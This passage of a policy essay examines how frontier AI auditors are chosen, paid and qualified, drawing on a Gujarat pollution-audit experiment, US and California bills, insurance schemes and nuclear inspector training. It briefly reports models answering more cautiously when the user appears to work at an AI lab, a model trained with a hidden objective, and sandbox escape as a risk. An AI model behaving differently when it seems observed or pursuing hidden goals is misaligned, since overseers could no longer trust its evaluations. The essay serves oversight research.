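The first premise holds wherever the developer chooses the auditor, as it does in Illinois and would under the FRONTIER Act. The second is less secure. A flattering audit is of little use to managers who are worried about their own models or who need a credible report to win over a bank or a defence ministry. Managers have the strongest reason to want a favourable report when an unfavourable one could bring a penalty or delay a release.

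The third premise is probably truer of AI than of most industries. An evaluator who wants a reassuring result can get one without falsifying anything. She can choose easier tests, or give up sooner when trying to get past the safeguards, and defend either choice as professional judgment.

The fourth depends on the numbers. Suppose a verifier makes $4 million a year from one client and expects to lose that client if it reports a serious fault. Losing its licence would cost it $40 million. If the chance of exposure is 5 percent, silence has an expected cost of $2 million and saves $4 million, so silence pays. If the chance is 20 percent, the expected cost is $8 million and honesty pays. (A later section takes up how well the threat of losing a licence works.)

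Financial auditing and credit rating provide some evidence. Arthur Andersen was earning millions in consulting fees from Enron while it audited the company's accounts (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). One study compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors, and their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. But a single scandal proves little about auditors in general, and companies that bring an agency a lot of business may differ from others in ways that also affect their ratings. An experiment can control for such differences.

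### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and waste water, and send the results to the plant and the regulator.

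The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, despite the scheme's strict formal safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed false reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

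The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new arrangement and left the rest under the old one. The new arrangement changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
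- Engineering colleges went back without warning and repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew that this could happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

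Towards the end, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old arrangement, so that the researchers could compare the two groups. Under the old arrangement, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. Under the new arrangement, such false readings were 80 percent less likely.

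Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new arrangement. This means the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a standard deviation was nearly seven times the legal limit. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the regulator's habit of reserving its harshest penalties for extreme violations, which meant that honest reports gave the dirtiest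 plants the most reason to reduce pollution.

#### Which change did the work?

The experiment cannot show which parts of the package mattered, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them and there were too few plants to test the parts separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some parts would have much effect alone. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants would keep looking for lenient ones. If auditors were assigned at random but nobody repeated their measurements, an auditor could keep the fee and invent the readings.

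The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. The pollution that auditors reported at treatment plants fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began in the second. This suggests that the bonuses had their own effect, provided nothing else changed at the same time. Audit firms that had recently had a reading checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old arrangement, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too.

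The Gujarat experiment doesn't prove that random assignment or pooled fees work on their own, but it is better evidence about what fails. The old scheme limited how long an auditor could stay with a plant and threatened cheats with decertification, and auditors cheated anyway. Decertification might have deterred them if anyone had been repeating their measurements.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to AI. The colleges could check a measurement by repeating it with the same equipment at the same outlet and comparing the numbers. Someone could similarly check a hacking test by rerunning it on the same version of a model with the same settings. But whether a safety framework is adequate is a judgment, so a second assessor's disagreement would not show that the first had cheated. Paying inspectors for accuracy would be particularly hard to copy, because most questions about catastrophic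 risk have no measured answer to score them against.

### What the American rules cover

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, has different rules for the two types of private inspector it would create. A developer may not hire a compliance auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it may not make the auditor's fee depend on the results. The audit report must list everyone who worked on it and any conflicts of interest they have.

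IVOs face a broader test. An applicant for a licence must demonstrate "its independence from the artificial intelligence industry", and the government must revoke the licence if a material change later compromises that independence. The Under Secretary's regulations would require IVOs to report their funding sources and check their staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. A senior person at the IVO must certify in every assessment report that the IVO has no such conflicts. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, would report each year on how independent the IVOs are.

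These provisions leave large gaps. The bill does not define "financial interest". The auditor's ordinary fee cannot count as one, because the bill allows it, but it is unclear whether a consulting contract like Andersen's with Enron would. The ban on result-dependent fees applies only to compliance auditors. The bill leaves it to regulations whether IVOs, which make the more important and more subjective judgments, may charge such fees. It is also unclear what independence from the industry means for a body whose clients are all AI developers. An IVO could hardly pass a test based on income, so the Under Secretary would probably have to look mainly at ownership and personnel.

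A ban on result-dependent fees also misses the usual way fees influence results. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $3 million whatever the report says, which satisfies the bill. The auditor still knows that the developer will read this year's report before deciding whether to hire it again for another $3 million. As long as the developer chooses its auditor, the auditor's income over several years depends on its findings, even though no single payment does. Nothing in the bill protects an auditor or an IVO from being replaced by its client.

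Under California's AB 1405, an auditor may not assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit, according to Mondaq. Auditors also may not evaluate their own earlier work or take on an audit where any interest, financial or otherwise, "would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity".

Someone who ran a developer's biological-weapons testing and left 13 months ago may now inspect her old team, though presumably not the tests she designed. A colleague who left the marketing department last week may join her, because he was never responsible for testing. An earlier version of the bill, summarised in LegiList's *AB 1405*, was stricter about him because it applied to any auditor the company had employed in the previous 12 months. The narrower rule keeps more of the scarce experts available. But former employees from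 any department may be loyal to old friends or own shares, and only the general objectivity test would cover that.

According to the digest of AB 1405 that CalMatters carried before the signing, the bill also bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company while they take part in the audit. This stops an inspector from negotiating a salary with the company during the audit, but she could still treat it leniently and apply for a job there soon after she finishes.

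Brundage and colleagues would close this gap by requiring a cooling-off period for inspectors who want to join a developer, as well as for developers' staff who want to become inspectors. They also want compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, whose careers the cooling-off periods would restrict, so that proposal at least is not self-serving.

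Disclosure is the weakest of these safeguards. Everyone in Gujarat knew who paid the auditors, but that did not improve their reports. Standard terms would do more, because a developer could no longer offer the contract to whichever auditor accepted the narrowest scope. It could still choose the auditor with the most lenient record, though. Brundage and colleagues seem aware of this, since they also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

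### An inspector with shares in a rival

Most conflict-of-interest rules are meant to catch an inspector who is too friendly with the company. They work less well for a former employee of one developer who still holds $3 million of its shares and is asked to inspect a competitor.

If an inspector owns $3 million of shares in her old employer and inspects a competitor, it isn't clear in advance whether the shares would make her harsher or more lenient. If a damning report on the competitor raised the value of her shares by 2 percent, she would make $60,000. But a scandal at one developer might also frighten investors away from the whole industry, or bring stricter rules for every developer, and then she would lose money. The shares could also distort particular findings. If she discovered a flaw that her old employer's models probably have too, she would have a reason to describe it as peculiar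 to the competitor.

The FRONTIER Act would let her work on a compliance audit, because its ban for auditors covers only financial interests between the auditor and the developer it audits, but the report would have to disclose her shares. The bill's test for IVOs is more relevant to her, since her shares tie her to the AI industry, but it applies to the organisation, and one employee's holdings might not disqualify it from a licence. AB 1405 would probably exclude her, although a lawyer could dispute whether her interest would "reasonably" impair her objectivity.

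The new edition of ISO/IEC 17020 comes closest to addressing the problem, because its type A rules extend to competing items. But owning shares in a company is not the same as owning its model, so an accreditation body would have to decide whether the rule covers shareholdings. If it does, and if ILAC's yes-or-no reading still applies, disclosing the conflict would not resolve it, and she would have to sell her shares.

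Koivula and Tlaie point out that some of the people qualified to assess AI models come from AI companies and usually cannot cash out their equity until a certain period has passed. A rule that excluded them all would shrink an already small pool of experts. But some rule must bar an inspector who still holds equity in her former employer from some inspections, or a competitor she inspects will have good grounds to reject all her findings.

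A reasonable compromise is to let her answer technical questions while a colleague with no such shares decides the findings and signs the report. She should not take part in any inspection of her old employer. The rules must also exempt holdings below a minimum size, or they would disqualify most people with a pension. For example, a $200,000 pension with 4 percent in Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, includes $8,000 of Alphabet shares, and a 2 percent rise in the share price would add $160.

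### Taking the choice away from the developer

The most direct remedy is for a public authority to assign the inspecting body. An inspecting body that the developer can neither choose nor drop has much less reason to please it. India's national environmental audit rules of 2025 assign registered auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), though Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* describes random allocation only as possible. Policy Circle also doubts that the regulators can make use of better audits, since nearly one in five posts at the central pollution board was vacant in May 2025.

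Assignment would be harder for frontier AI. In the experiment's first year, Gujarat had 42 audit firms for hundreds of plants. The United States might have three or four IVOs for about as many developers, and only one of them might know much about biological weapons. A lottery would have to be limited to IVOs that are competent for the task and have no conflict of interest with the developer. The developer would also want some right to object, for instance if an IVO had leaked another client's secrets. It should have to give a reason and let the authority decide, because an unlimited right to object would in effect let it choose its own IVO.

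Supporters of IVOs also worry that assignment would end the competition that is supposed to make verifiers better. Fathom is the leading advocate of the model, but its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* accepts that a competitive marketplace fits voluntary verification more naturally than compulsory verification, and leaves open whether there should be only one IVO. Verifiers could still compete for the authority's approval instead of the developer's.

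Assigning verifiers also gives power to the person who does it. An official could send the strictest verifier to a company that had annoyed the minister and the mildest to a political donor. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would be the natural choice to assign verifiers, but would have little protection from political pressure. A published lottery would limit opportunities for favouritism, which is a reason to prefer it to case-by-case selection even where an official could make better matches.

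#### Pooled fees

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would collect money from the developers and both select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05 percent of what it invests in general-purpose AI. The largest companies, which invest $19 billion to $100 billion, would each contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what big listed companies pay their financial auditors.

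A pool removes the link between one developer's money and one inspector's income, but the industry as a whole keeps its influence. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade body, to start the fund, and contributors who thought the assessors had become too strict could stop paying. A compulsory levy would avoid this. The FRONTIER Act already requires the Under Secretary to charge large developers fees that cover the cost of registering them, so Congress could extend that provision to inspections. The Gujarat pool doesn't show how well a levy would work, because the researchers raised the money themselves and charged the plants nothing.

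#### Rotation

Under rotation, an inspecting body must leave a client after a fixed period. Britain requires it for the auditors of listed companies, and Koivula and Tlaie want it for AI. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of rotation after Enron, but Congress did not adopt it.

Rotation helps when inspectors grow close to the people they inspect, but it does less about the choice of inspector. The company also picks the successor, and an auditor known to be lenient will find another client when its term ends. That is a plausible reason why Gujarat's three-year limit achieved so little. Rotation is also expensive where inspectors need months to learn a developer's systems, and it spreads each developer's secrets across more outside organisations. It would make more sense combined with assignment, since an authority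 that chooses the inspecting body can also decide when replacing it is worth these drawbacks.

### Making insurers pay for bad inspections

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes instead that developers be required to buy liability insurance, with insurers assessing the risk. Unlike a verifier, which keeps its fee even if it passes a dangerous model, an insurer may have to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to inspect carefully and to charge careless developers more.

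Inspection and insurance have been combined before. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association that both inspected and insured boilers, and it grew into the TÜV inspection bodies that now check German cars, as Koivula and Tlaie recount. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI describes another way insurers can improve safety. Fireproofing a house also protects the houses next door, but the owner isn't rewarded for that and may not do it. An insurer that covers the whole street saves money on all the houses, so it has more reason to promote fireproofing.

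In one version of the idea, from Trout (2024), the state runs the scheme and charges developers a fee for each large training run, based on the effective computing power it uses. A fee based only on computing power would raise money without rewarding safety, because a careful developer and a reckless one would pay the same for the same training run. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to issue catastrophe bonds, whose investors receive regular payments but risk losing their money if a defined disaster happens.

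An insurer pays only what its client owes, so if courts would not hold a developer responsible for a catastrophe, the insurer would lose little from one. For this reason, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* that insurance probably won't work without liability. It is also uncertain how much weight an audit under California's SB 813 would carry in court, which makes the insurer's exposure harder to predict.

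Insurers may not want the business either. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* blames a lack of information. Insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist, so they can't tell whether customers become careless once insured or whether the riskiest ones are the most eager to buy. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify their customers' security. CSIS is writing mostly about companies that use AI, but an insurer would know even less about a developer's unreleased model.

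Insurers also cannot cover the worst outcomes in full. Suppose a lax inspection raises the yearly chance of a $500 billion catastrophe by one percentage point, and the policy pays at most $10 billion. The added expected harm is $5 billion a year, of which the insurer bears $100 million. The insurer therefore has ample reason to spend $20 million on a proper inspection, but none to demand a precaution that costs $1 billion, even though the precaution would be worth about five times that to everyone else.

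The developer would presumably choose its insurer too, and would tend to choose the cheapest. That may be the insurer that has underestimated the risk most, and because catastrophes are so rare, it could go on doing so for many years. Compulsory insurance would still improve on the present bills if the insurer, rather than the developer, hired the IVO, because the IVO's client would then lose money when the IVO missed something. But insurers would need reliable inspections before they could set a sensible price, so a government could not wait for the insurance market to produce the inspectors.

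## Qualifications of inspectors

An inspector can be independent and still lack the expertise to test a model properly. Suppose an inspector with no ties to any developer asks a model fifty questions about growing dangerous viruses. The model refuses to answer nearly all of them, and the inspector reports that the model could not help anyone make a weapon. This honest report misleads the public as badly as a corrupt inspector's would. A refusal does not show that the model is unable to answer, so a specialist would have tried to get past the refusals before reporting a conclusion.

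### People, teams and organisations

Rules about competence can apply to a person, a team or an organisation. A qualified person has met a stated condition for doing a job, such as passing an examination or working under supervision for a year. The members of a competent team together have every skill a particular inspection needs. Accreditation applies to a whole organisation and depends partly on how it chooses and supervises its staff.

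Individual qualifications, team competence and firm accreditation do not guarantee one another. A team of qualified inspectors is not competent to carry out a biological-weapons assessment if none of them knows any biology. An accredited firm can win a contract because of its best inspectors and then send its trainees. Accreditation bodies try to prevent this by checking how a firm manages its staff. UKAS's *RG 0 Guidelines on the competence of personnel undertaking engineering inspections* (2023) gives inspection firms and the assessors who check them the same guidance on the personnel clause of ISO/IEC 17020.

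A certificate or degree is evidence that an inspector can do the work well, but it can go out of date. Someone who passed an examination in testing chatbots in 2023 may still hold the certificate without knowing how to test an AI agent that works unsupervised for two days. The skills and knowledge expected of inspectors change in older fields too. When the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) last revised its guidance, it replaced "writing skills" in one list with an ability to follow formal procedures, and added an understanding of deterioration to another.

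### Training a reactor inspector

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants, requires new inspectors to qualify within 24 months under its *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025). They work through three "journals", which are lists of courses, study tasks and practical exercises that someone more experienced must sign off. One covers the basics, another general inspection skills, and the third a technical speciality such as fire protection, cybersecurity or radiation safety.

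The study topics in the NRC's *Basic Level Training and Qualification Journal* (2025) include an inspector's objectivity and professional conduct, the handling of allegations, and the enforcement programme, so trainees learn early what to do if a plant worker privately reports a falsified record. The NRC allots 14 hours to a task on quality-assurance programmes, in which trainees learn how a plant keeps out counterfeit and fraudulent parts.

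The basic stage takes several months, according to the NRC's *General Overview of the Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2023). Once a supervisor certifies completion, the trainee may do limited inspection work under detailed supervision, perhaps a few procedures or a small part of several. She then takes courses in gathering information, inspecting in the field and finding the root cause of a failure, along with technical training for her speciality. Most written examinations have a pass mark of 70 percent. An inspector of plant operations also has to learn the manufacturer's design used at her site, and if the NRC moves her, she has up to two years to complete the training for the new site. Managers can give credit for earlier experience, but they have to record their reasons.

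An oral board then questions her for about two hours. It has at least three members, including a manager, and her own supervisor may not chair it. The board describes situations she might meet at a plant and asks what she would do. The NRC tells boards to limit the number of technical questions and not to test a candidate's memory for facts. The board can recommend her for full qualification, tell her to work on her weaknesses and come back, or recommend that she not get another chance. A senior official makes the final decision.

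Once qualified, an inspector at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can inspect independently, but her qualification lapses if she skips the required refresher training. She may also need new training when the NRC changes a procedure she uses.

Resident inspectors, who are stationed at a plant, can qualify in another way. NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025) requires only a few formal courses. The trainee practises each task with a mentor and asks for an assessment when she feels ready. The mentor watches her do the task and records either "met standards" or "not ready yet", with reasons. In one exercise a colleague presents her with an allegation, and she must recognise it as one, judge its urgency and record the details accurately. Before she moves to a site permanently, her branch chief watches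 her do routine inspection work. For the final assessment she receives realistic problems 30 to 45 days ahead, investigates them and presents her conclusions to a board.

The NRC's programme for resident inspectors is the better model for frontier AI, because embedded assessors also work on site and a long list of compulsory courses would be out of date before anyone finished it. An AI inspector who began a two-year course in December 2024 would be graduating now, having learned to test models that hardly anyone still uses. The NRC's manual sets out what the agency requires, but it is not evidence that the programme's graduates find more faults than less trained inspectors would. The agency judges the programme mainly by board results and feedback from staff.

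The NRC's rule for outside specialists would also work well for AI inspectorates. A technical expert who has never qualified as an inspector may help with an inspection, but only under the guidance of someone who has. This lets the agency bring in a metallurgist for a week without requiring two years of training.

Finally, the programme adds to the supply of inspectors, because the NRC hires people who cannot yet do the job and pays them while they learn. A licensing examination only selects among people trained elsewhere. A private verifier has less reason to pay for long training, since a developer could hire its trainees once they qualify. A state inspectorate would also lose some trainees, but it does not have to recoup the cost of training them.

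### Hiring from the inspected profession

Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, mainly recruits people who have taught and managed in schools, then trains them to inspect. Many of its part-time inspectors still work in schools. A former head teacher can tell whether pupils are calm or frightened, and teachers are more likely to accept criticism from someone who has done their job.

Inspectors need more than experience in the profession. In 2015 Ofsted began hiring its part-time inspectors directly instead of through private contractors. The British press reported at the time that Ofsted turned down about 1,200 of some 3,000 inspectors.

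An inspectorate for frontier AI would have to hire partly from the industry it inspects, as Ofsted does, because people mostly learn to train very large models by working for a company that trains them. This creates conflicts of interest, and former insiders may also share the industry's blind spots. If every developer lets its internal models run experiments overnight unsupervised, an inspector who did the same for five years may not think to ask about it.

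### What the AI rules require

No AI law or bill has anything like the NRC's programme. The FRONTIER Act, still before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a compliance auditor to have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience of "employing or contracting with" experts in the safety of frontier models. A large accountancy firm could therefore qualify by having hired the right specialists. The clause would not require the firm to use those specialists on any particular audit, although the audit report would have to list everyone who took part.

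The Illinois law, SB 315, requires auditors to have "appropriate experience", as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) summarises it. In Illinois and under the federal bill's audit clause, the developer hires the auditor and so is the first to judge whether the auditor is competent. An official who disagreed would probably have to take the developer to court.

The federal bill is stricter about IVOs. Before licensing one, the Under Secretary must approve a plan that sets out the technical qualifications of the people who will carry out assessments, including subcontractors. Expert panels could advise on the decision. But the bill specifies no degree, examination or minimum experience, so the strictness of the check would depend on regulations that nobody has written yet.

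California's AB 1405 requires auditors to register, list any relevant certifications or accreditations, describe their services and supply a standard operating procedure that refers to applicable standards. Mondaq mentions no minimum, so an auditor with no certifications could apparently register. The law also treats licensed accountants as meeting some of its independence and reporting requirements. This avoids duplicate rules, but an accountancy licence does not require any knowledge of AI. SB 813 requires an independent verification organisation (IVO) to demonstrate expertise, including in choosing the metrics and methods for its assessments.

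The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is more specific about skills. Developers may sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. With some exceptions, signatories agree to use outside evaluators with significant expertise in the relevant risk and with skill and experience in evaluating models. The evaluators also need good information security and must agree to protect confidential material. A developer that searches early and finds nobody suitable may proceed without outside evaluators, but must allow for the added uncertainty.

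ISO/IEC 42006, also from 2025, instead sets requirements, including staff competence, for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how an organisation manages its AI. An auditor who meets those requirements should be able to check that a developer has a sound procedure for assessing risk, but may never have tried to break a model's safeguards.

| Rule | Who must be competent | How they show it | Is it compulsory? |
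|---|---|---|---|
| NRC programme | Each inspector | Signed-off tasks and an assessment board | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | The auditor | Appropriate experience | Yes, but no set credential |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The audit organisation | "Demonstrated competence" | It would be, but no set credential |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | The organisation and its assessors | Government approval of the licence plan | The organisation would need a licence |
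| California AB 1405 | Nobody, beyond disclosure | A list of credentials held | Registration will be |
| California SB 813 | The organisation | Expertise shown to a state agency | No |
| EU code of practice | The outside evaluators | Expertise in the risk and experience of evaluation | Only for developers that sign |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The certification body and its auditors | Assessment by an accreditation body | Only for accreditation |

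In the strict sense, a mandatory qualification is one that a person must obtain before doing the work. Of the rules in the table, only the NRC's requires one. Among the AI rules, the federal IVO licence would come closest, because no organisation could act as an IVO without it, but individual assessors would not need a qualification.

### What AI auditors think of certification

The laws probably name no examination because the field has none it trusts. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) draws on interviews, held between November 2024 and February 2025, with 15 people who work in AI auditing, model evaluation, technical standards, or training and certification. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, ran the study jointly with CDT. The participants included METR's head of policy and the heads of ForHumanity and BABL AI, which train and certify AI auditors.

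The interviewees broadly agreed that AI auditing requires technical knowledge, knowledge of law and policy, and experience of managing risk. They thought it unlikely that any one person would have all three in depth, so they preferred a team of specialists to generalists. Groves and colleagues add that the specialists have to understand one another. For example, an engineer may be unable to design a test for a legal duty until a lawyer explains what would count as breaking it.

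Nearly all the interviewees favoured some form of certification for individuals or accreditation for firms. They disagreed about who should provide it, and many suggested their own organisation. They also had doubts about existing certificates. One said that some "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that it is hard to tell which are which. Another said that people with long experience do not need one. Groves and colleagues point out that if only newcomers get certified, a certificate could become a sign of inexperience.

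Certificates can also go out of date quickly. One interviewee described the methods for evaluating AI agents as "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. Groves and colleagues recommend modular certificates with separate tracks, which would let an auditor learn to test agents without requalifying in everything else.

Some interviewees thought that poor standards would hold back even good auditors. One complained that a company can meet certain criteria in ISO/IEC 42001 by doing either very little or an enormous amount. Even a well-trained auditor has to record the company as compliant in either case.

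Fifteen people cannot represent a whole field. Several of them had a commercial interest in certification, so their doubts about it are more persuasive than their support.

### Should the law require a qualification?

The case for requiring inspectors to hold a qualification rests on roughly these four claims: better inspectors reach better findings, the people who rely on those findings cannot tell good inspectors from bad ones, a qualification can be used to tell them apart, and the improvement justifies having fewer inspectors. All four claims must be true for the case to hold, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

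#### Better inspectors reach better findings

The most direct evidence comes from factories that supply global brands. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions. Audit teams with more training or more experience reported more violations, but auditors reported fewer at factories they had audited before.

Those auditors were not assigned at random, so the better-trained teams may have gone to worse factories in ways the analysis missed. A longer list of violations could also mean that an auditor was stricter rather than more accurate. But auditors with more training or experience reported more violations, as one would expect, and it is hard to see why having less of either would make an inspector more accurate.

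Inspectors need independence as well as skill. The Gujarat audit firms that worked under both arrangements evidently knew how to measure pollution, so more training would not have changed much at the plants that paid them.

Skill probably matters more in AI than in factories, because an AI inspector often has to make a fault appear before she can record it. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI laboratory. An embedded inspector who did not know this might test a model from a company account and overestimate how cautious it is with customers.

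#### The people who rely on findings cannot judge the inspector

Licensing laws usually protect customers who know less than the professional they hire, just as most patients cannot judge a surgeon's technique. Frontier developers, by contrast, employ many of the people best able to judge an evaluator, but they may not want to hire the best one even if they can recognise her.

People who read the report or live with the risk need protecting because they cannot tell whether "no evidence of dangerous capability" came from a month of skilled attacks or an afternoon of bad questions. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to check an inspector's competence. It does not settle whether that check should be an examination, a licence for the organisation or an official's review of the team's CVs.

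#### A qualification identifies competent people

Research on other occupations gives mixed support for this claim. *What Does Certification Tell Us About Teacher Effectiveness?* (Kane, Rockoff and Staiger, 2008) compared New York City teachers who had entered the job by different routes. Certification made little difference to pupils' test scores on average, but teachers with the same certification status differed widely in their effect on those scores.

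Licensing had more encouraging results for midwives in the early twentieth century. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared American states and cities that began to license midwives at different times, and found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by several percent. Many midwives at the time had no formal training, and basic knowledge about hygiene could save lives. The difference between the two studies suggests that a qualification helps most when many people in the job lack skills that examiners know how to test.

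Some of the skills needed for AI inspection can be examined. An examiner can test whether a candidate keeps proper records, protects secrets and understands how easily a model can score well on a test by chance. These skills matter and do not change with each new model. It is much harder to write an examination that identifies people who can find a fault nobody has seen before.

A practical assessment like that of the NRC's resident programme would test candidates better. An examiner could train a small model with a hidden flaw, give candidates a week with it and see who finds the flaw and who can prove it. Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar exercise in 2025 with a model trained to pursue a hidden objective, and three of the four teams discovered the objective. The examiner would need to plant new flaws regularly, or candidates would learn to look for the old ones.

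#### The improvement is worth having fewer inspectors

Blair and Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, compared neighbouring areas across US state borders where only one state licensed an occupation. They estimated that licensing reduces the number of people working in an occupation by 17 to 27 percent on average.

Suppose a mandatory qualification had the same effect on AI inspectors, and the number of inspections fell in proportion. If 17 percent of inspectors left, the rest would have to catch about 1.2 times as many faults per inspection (1/0.83) to find the same total. If 27 percent left, they would have to catch about 1.37 times as many. An average inspector who used to find half of the serious faults would need to find between 60 and 68 percent.

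That calculation undervalues qualifications, because a bad inspection can be worse than none if it reassures people who would otherwise have stayed cautious. It also understates the harm of requiring them, because it treats inspectors as interchangeable. If only four people outside the developers can properly assess how much a model can help with viruses, and one of them refuses to sit an examination, that is a far greater loss than one inspector in a hundred.

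If the standard is too high at the start and too few inspectors qualify, the FRONTIER Act's duty to retain an IVO might never begin, and developers that signed the EU code could go ahead without outside evaluators.

Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. They also want governments to monitor the supply of auditors and, if it falls short, consider paying for training or encouraging new firms. A tiered scheme would exclude fewer people than a single high standard, because newcomers could do simpler work while they learned.

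On this evidence, the law should not yet require every member of an inspection team to have a qualification. There is a better case for requiring the person who leads the inspection and signs the report to have one, provided the qualification tests practical work and gives credit for experience. Before each inspection, the organisation should also have to show that its team has the skills the inspection needs. Specialists could then take part without the qualification, as they do at the NRC.

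### Who should be on the team

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team should mirror the development team role for role, and that a role with no counterpart on the audit team "can't be audited". Taken literally, this would require a team almost as varied as the developer's own staff. A more practical test is whether the team includes, for each department it inspects, someone who would notice if that department's staff said something plausible but false.

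At a minimum, Brundage and colleagues expect deep expertise in evaluating AI, in safety, in security and in governance, with further specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. Few organisations have all of this, so they suggest that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and subcontract parts of it. A large accountancy firm might join with a small group of model testers, for example. For a full inspection of a frontier developer, a workable team would include:

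- A lead inspector who can plan an inspection, interview people who would rather not talk, and write findings that survive a challenge from the company's lawyers.
- A machine-learning engineer who has trained large models and can read training code and logs, for instance to establish whether the model that the company tested is the one it released.
- An evaluation specialist who can design tests, draw out abilities that a model does not readily show, and work out whether a result could be due to chance.
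- A security engineer who can judge how an outsider might steal the model weights, or how a model might get out of its sandbox.
- An expert in each danger under examination, such as a virologist, who might be needed for only a few days and may require a security clearance.
- Someone trained in law and corporate risk, who can trace a release decision through emails and minutes and find out who really had the power to stop it.

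One person may fill two of these roles, and a narrow compliance audit might need only three of the six. Teams of this size are at least practicable, since METR has one at Anthropic and Apollo Research has one at OpenAI.

#### The researcher and the auditor

An inspecting body's best candidates may each have half of what it needs. For example, a brilliant researcher with no audit training and a certified auditor who cannot read training code might have to check a developer's statement that its new model failed a test of biological-weapons knowledge and was therefore safe to release.

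A researcher opens the test code and sees that it limits the length of the model's answers. Most answers stopped halfway, so the model scored badly on questions it could have answered. She tells the engineer who wrote the test, and he fixes it that evening. She does not save a copy of the code or note which version she read. When the report comes out a month later, the company says the test never had such a limit, and she cannot prove otherwise.

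The auditor would have copied the file, recorded the time, asked a second employee to confirm what it was and found out who had approved the test. But she would not have noticed the limit. She would have found a test report with a date and the right signature, and passed the developer.

The NRC's rule would have the researcher work under the auditor's guidance. That works for reactors because a qualified reactor inspector also understands reactors. At an AI developer, the auditor would be supervising work she could not understand. Brundage and colleagues mention a similar risk, that a lead auditor might be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work.

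It would be better to divide authority between the auditor and the researcher. The auditor should decide how the team collects and stores evidence, and the researcher should decide what the technical evidence means. Both should sign the report, which should record any disagreement between them.

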